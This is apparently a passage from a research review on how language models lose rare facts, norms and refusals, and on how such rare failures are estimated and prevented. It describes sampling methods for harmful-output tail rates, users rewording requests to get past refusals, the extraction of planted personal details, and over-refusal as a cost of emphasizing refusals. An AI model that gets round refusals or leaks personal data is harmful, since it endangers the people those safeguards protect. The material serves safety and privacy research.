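Rare items can be lost even when models have unlimited capacity. Suppose each model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, then generates a dataset of the same size to train its successor. An item that should appear once on average has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of not appearing at all. Once an item is missing from one dataset, it can't return in later ones.

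If the item appears twice, the next model expects to write it twice, which makes it safer. If it appears once, it faces the same risk again. Let qₙ be the probability that the item has disappeared after n generations. Then

qₙ₊₁ = exp(qₙ − 1), starting from q₀ = 0.

This gives 37% after one generation, 53% after two and 84% after ten. The same method works for items that start out more common:

| Expected appearances at the start | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
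|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |

The average number of appearances per item stays the same. An item that appeared once in the first dataset and survives ten generations appears about six times in the last, which offsets the items that vanished. An evaluation that measured only the average frequency of rare items would therefore show no change, even though most of them had disappeared.

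Adding real data makes the loss reversible. If half of every dataset is a fresh sample of human text, the item has a 39% chance of appearing in that half each time. In the long run it is missing from about 42% of the datasets, but it keeps reappearing. If developers instead keep the original documents, an item in those documents never leaves the data, though its share can still shrink. If nine generations of model output never mention it, its share of the accumulated data falls to a tenth of what it was originally.

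### What changes the odds

Real models don't reproduce frequencies perfectly. A model may fail to learn an item that appears once, in which case the item is lost to its successor in a single generation. Settings that remove improbable tokens have the same effect, and preference training that makes answers more uniform also lowers the chance that a rare one appears. However, a model that has learned a rule can produce cases it never saw, so a regular past tense like "winnowed" can reappear after generations of absence, though an irregular one like "smote" probably can't.

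A filter may remove rare items because unusual text looks like an error. If it keeps only half of an item's appearances in every generation, the chance of losing the item within ten generations rises from 84% to 99.9%. But a filter that removes false statements may help a rare true one survive, because fewer false statements compete with it. Developers can also ask a model for rare cases, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about AI systems. If they double an item's expected count in every generation, the chance of ever losing it is only about 20%. They could stop once the item was common enough. This works only for cases that someone knows to ask for and that the model can still describe correctly.

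### Reading the first compression from the second

When a fact disappears after pruning, training must have stored it somewhere. Damage from pruning can't explain why the uncompressed model fails on other facts. The evidence doesn't support the broader inference that what a shrunken model loses is what mattered least in pretraining.

The order in which facts and behaviours are lost is a poorer guide. Quantization can disturb a frequent behaviour that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives, yet leave a rare fact intact. Quantizing to the same number of bits can also weaken refusals in one model and strengthen them in another. Repeated training on model output does lose rare items first, but chance alone would cause this even in a model with unlimited capacity. The 4-bit pretraining experiments are more relevant to the first compression because they change how a model learns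 from the original data. In those experiments, the rarest learnable facts were the last to catch up.

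## How can rare behaviours be measured and preserved?

Rare behaviours barely affect average scores. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 ordinary requests, and ten of them (0.1%) call for an unusual response, such as breaking a confidence to save a life. If a model loses that behaviour completely, its average falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model that scores around 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. A developer can measure the loss directly by writing 300 of these rare requests, whereas finding 300 in ordinary use would take about 300,000 requests.

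### What zero failures can rule out

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about (ln 20)/n, or 3/n. So if a test of n trials finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, argue that near-perfect benchmark scores hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A model with 99.9% reliability fails a hundred times as often as one with 99.999%, and confirming the higher figure takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Confirming a rate that low would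 take three billion trials without a harmful output. Even a failure rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average if a model handles a million requests a day.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. The trials must also be independent, so 30,000 answers to one question reveal little about other questions.

A model can also fail only occasionally when asked the same question repeatedly, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to models with safety training. For each request, they collected one answer built from the most probable token at each step, then 10,000 random samples. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

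| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model graded the answers, and with so many samples its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. But OLMo's result implies that the grader wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of OLMo's safe answers. Unless the grader was much less accurate on the other models, most of Llama's 74% is not due to false alarms.

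### Measuring a failure by making it common

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate these rates, called importance sampling. They shift the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by

its probability under the original model / its probability under the altered model.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

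Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure whether fine-tuning has made a failure rarer. In their main example, they fine-tuned a model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand trials typically produced no failures before or after fine-tuning, so that many trials couldn't show that the fine-tuning had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand trials to show a difference.

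Their method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to each token's probability, then exaggerates the reversal:

ln p_α = ln p_base + α × (ln p_base − ln p_tuned), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Larger values make the failure more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%. The token probabilities of those failures show how fast the failure rate falls as α decreases. For example, if the rate fell by a factor of 5.5 for each unit of α, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 100,000 answers. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

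However, the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of a model that insults people. If the alteration makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", the extrapolation misses insults that use "buffoon". Reichherzer and colleagues saw a similar problem in longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and reweighting sometimes gave badly wrong estimates. All these methods also need access to the model's probabilities and a definition of the failure in advance.

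### Forecasting the riskiest request

A developer may also want to know how the model will respond to requests that nobody has tested yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the riskiest requests in a small sample. For each request, they measure the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

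score = −ln(−ln p).

The forecasting method assumes that the score of the riskiest request in n rises linearly with ln n. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it to larger n. On the line in the invented example below, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | −ln p of the riskiest | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Sample |
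| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. The researchers also forecast how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

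Low risks can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same source as the sample, so they don't account for people who adapt their requests to get past a refusal. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually forecasts too high, which is the safer error, but can forecast too low if the sample misses a rare kind of request that often causes failures. Suppose, for instance, that one request in 10,000 reveals a planned attack and the model keeps such plans secret. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted to the other requests can't be used to detect the failure.

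### Tests with known frequencies

To make sure a test includes rare content, developers can group its questions by how common their subjects are. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divided PopQA into three frequency bands. GPT-3.5, an older model, answered 50.3% of questions correctly in the most common band, 36.4% in the middle and 22.7% in the rarest. With about a thousand questions in each band, such scores have a margin of error of at most about three points.

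Popularity is only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training, and rare subjects may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting items in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They removed 7,540 documents that already matched the planted material. They also trained paired models of the same design on the same text without the insertions. If both models in a pair can complete a passage, the one trained with the insertions may not have memorized it.

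The paired models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on the larger dataset. This differs from the near-constant number of planted documents that Souly and colleagues found, probably because they increased model size along with dataset size, while this comparison used a single model size.

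Memorization also depended on when the planted items appeared in training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on them only in the first quarter had not retained them at the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout.

The same design could measure how many exposures an invented norm needs before a model can describe it, apply it on request or mention it unprompted. But training every model twice is expensive, and even Wei and colleagues' larger dataset was small compared with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

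### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

Models don't learn facts that appear below a threshold frequency, so one remedy is to make each fact more frequent without increasing the whole collection's share of the training data. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million invented biographies mixed into web text. When biographies made up 30% of the data, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 2.09 points, just over the researchers' 2-point limit, and the model still recalled almost none of the facts. The researchers then discarded some biographies at random so that the rest appeared more often, and the loss in accuracy stayed within the limit.

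| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Almost zero |
| 62.5% | Almost zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Training on half of the collection of real Wikipedia biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned. However, the model cannot learn the discarded facts.

The second method keeps every biography and adds short versions that list only the person's name, birth date and occupation. A full biography averages about 150 tokens. If a short version takes 15, adding one for each biography roughly doubles how often the main facts appear but lengthens the text by only a tenth. In the experiment, adding short versions equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% increased it twentyfold. The biographies' overall share of the training data stayed at 10%. The short versions don't help with details they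 leave out, such as why a person was important.

### Labelling the source

Developers can also label the useful text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk biographies, putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of useful knowledge from 20-fold to 2-fold at 100 exposures, and the loss disappeared at 300. The models had no instruction to favour the labelled text. The label may help by separating the two kinds of text inside the model, so that learning from one interferes less with learning from the other.

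*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on real web text by putting the website's name before each document. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model while using 33% less data. Scrambled website names also worked, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. Adding the names took almost no extra computation, but models trained only on documents with names did worse when the names were missing, so the final 10% of training left them out. The benchmarks measured general ability, so they don't show how much rare knowledge the names helped preserve.

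Labels don't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels could make models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage, probably because the models had relied on the label during training.

### Separate memory for rare knowledge

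Rare facts could also be stored in separate parameters, where common text rarely overwrites them. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. Each group can have its own block of parameters. When the model reads a question, a search program finds the closest groups and loads their blocks alongside the main model. During training, only documents on similar topics change a given block.

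The researchers tested this by asking models for the atomic numbers of elements. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% on the elements that appear least often in the data. It scored 83% with added memory blocks about a tenth of its size, loaded from a bank of 21 billion parameters. The model with memory also trained on twice as much text, which may explain part of the gain. On a broader set of knowledge tests, the original model scored 49.7%. After the extra training, it scored 51.3% with a general-purpose block of the same size and 54.9% with blocks chosen for each question, so choosing the blocks by question helped.

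Loading the blocks added about 5% to the time needed to generate 40 tokens. The main drawback is that the bank takes up 42 gigabytes of storage.

### Looking things up

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents when someone asks a question, so it doesn't need to have memorized the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that search programs also do worse on rare subjects. Contriever, which searches by meaning, found a passage with the right answer for 80.0% of questions about common subjects but only 52.3% of those about rare ones. For instance, it confused Pope John XIX with John X of Antioch. Training it on 22,000 generated questions about rare subjects raised the second figure to 74.5%.

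With the improved search, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 41.4% on the rarest subjects, but only from 50.3% to 52.1% on common ones. A simple keyword search helped with rare subjects but lowered accuracy on common ones to 42.6%, so poor documents can make a model worse at questions it could have answered from memory. Retrieval also takes more computation because it makes the prompt longer. In Pouransari and colleagues' comparison, their 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 1.7 times the usual computation when it retrieved from Wikipedia and 1.1 times with memory blocks. It also scored higher on knowledge tests with the blocks (52.4% versus 49.2%). For a smaller model, combining retrieval and memory blocks worked better than using either alone.

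### Repeating safety examples

Developers can protect a refusal during fine-tuning by mixing earlier safety examples into the new data, which researchers call replay. This may be necessary, since Wei and colleagues found that their planted items disappeared when the model stopped seeing them. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, adding about 3% safety examples was enough to teach new refusals. At that rate, a developer with 20,000 new examples would add only about 600 old ones, though protecting existing refusals may take a different amount.

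The replayed examples should be spread throughout the new data, since Huang and colleagues found that models learned rare tasks less well when the examples were clustered. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model keeps the exceptions as well as the rule. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may not have the original examples and would then have to write its own.

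### Explaining the principle

An example can include the reason for a response as well as the response. Kim and Kim's models kept more exceptions when the example answers gave only reasons, without a stock refusal, though they also answered slightly more harmful requests.

A reason may also help a model apply an exception to new cases. Suppose a training example shows an assistant reporting a planned attack that someone mentioned in confidence. A model could learn this as a narrow exception about attacks. If the example explains that confidentiality protects people's trust but matters less than a life, the same principle also covers a case where someone confides that a friend has taken an overdose. One principle could then replace many separate exceptions and use less of the model's capacity.

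Writing explanations takes more work than writing stock answers, and the explanation has to be the real reason for the rule. There is little evidence that explaining a rule helps a model apply it in unfamiliar situations. A model might learn to repeat the explanation without acting on it, so developers need to test the model on new cases, including ones where the usual wording suggests the wrong response.

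### Which remedies suit which content?

A model can look up a fact when someone asks for it, but a refusal has to work even when the user doesn't want it to, and a minority norm may matter to people who don't know to ask about it. Researchers have tested the first five remedies below mainly on facts and general knowledge, so most entries for norms and refusals are inferences from how the remedies work.

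| Remedy | Facts | Norms | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding some items | Useful if many are dispensable | Could remove a small group's norm entirely | Could remove the only examples of an exception |
| Compact restatement | Very useful | Keeps the rule but may lose its conditions | Same risk as for norms |
| Source labels | Useful | May link a norm to the people who hold it | Risky if the refusal comes to depend on the label |
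| Separate memory | Very useful | Could store detailed accounts of a norm | Unreliable if the right block doesn't load |
| Retrieval | Very useful | Helps when someone asks about the norm | Works only if the system always checks the rule |
| Replay | Impractical for very large collections | Useful during later training | Probably the best protection during fine-tuning |
| Explanations | Little help with arbitrary facts | Promising | Promising, especially for exceptions |

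A hospital's confidentiality policy could need several of these methods. The model should learn the principle in training, with replay to protect it later, and could look up which colleague to tell and how quickly.

### Who decides what gets more room?

Making one item more frequent makes others rarer. If a developer doubles the share of some content from 1% of the training data to 2%, everything else shrinks by about 1%, and only items just above their threshold frequency risk falling below it. But if fifty groups each have 1% and all double their share, nothing is left for the other half of the data. Trying to keep a little of everything can also fail. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned almost none of the biographies when 62.5% of them were kept instead of 56.25%.

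True facts compete for a model's capacity but don't contradict each other. Norms can also compete for influence over the same answer, and more capacity doesn't settle these conflicts. For example, a model that recommends one view more often when nobody has specified a viewpoint must recommend others less often. Emphasizing refusals can likewise make a model less helpful with harmless requests.

Developers make these choices when they filter data, decide how much of each kind to include and choose what to test. They may favour some groups without intending to, since a test set that leaves out a group can't show that the model has stopped serving it. Publishing results for rare content separately would make the losses visible. People who hold a norm could also help write the tests. But someone still has to decide which groups to consult and what to do when their norms conflict or permit harm.

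Retrieval and separate memory reduce the competition for capacity in the main model. A hospital or religious community could maintain its own documents or memory blocks without displacing anyone else's material from that model, but whoever runs the system would still control which collection it searches first.

### When rare content should be lost

Some rare facts should not survive compression. A private person's home address and an obscure historical date may each appear on only a few web pages, so a method that helps the model remember the date may also help it remember the address. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

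Wei and colleagues tested how easily someone could extract personal details from their models. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for someone who already knew most of its details to extract the missing ones with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for someone who knew only the name. Rewording the biographies didn't prevent the leaks. Someone who knew only the name got more accurate answers from the large model when it was trained on many versions of each biography than when it was trained on exact copies.

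The researchers suggest training on more data and placing sensitive text early, so that the model is more likely to forget it. But both methods also make the model more likely to forget useful rare facts, unless developers first separate them from private ones. Removing private text before training is more selective, although developers have to find it first.

Removing knowledge afterwards is harder. With retrieval, a developer can delete a document from the collection, but the model may still have learned its contents in training. Memory blocks partly solve this problem. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the most relevant sixteenth of the memory bank, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so some of the knowledge evidently remained elsewhere.

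A failed attempt to extract a private fact doesn't prove that the model no longer stores it. Wei and colleagues also planted chats that indirectly revealed things about their users. The model did little better than guessing when given a username and asked to choose the matching description from ten, but it was right up to 34% of the time when given the description and asked for the username.
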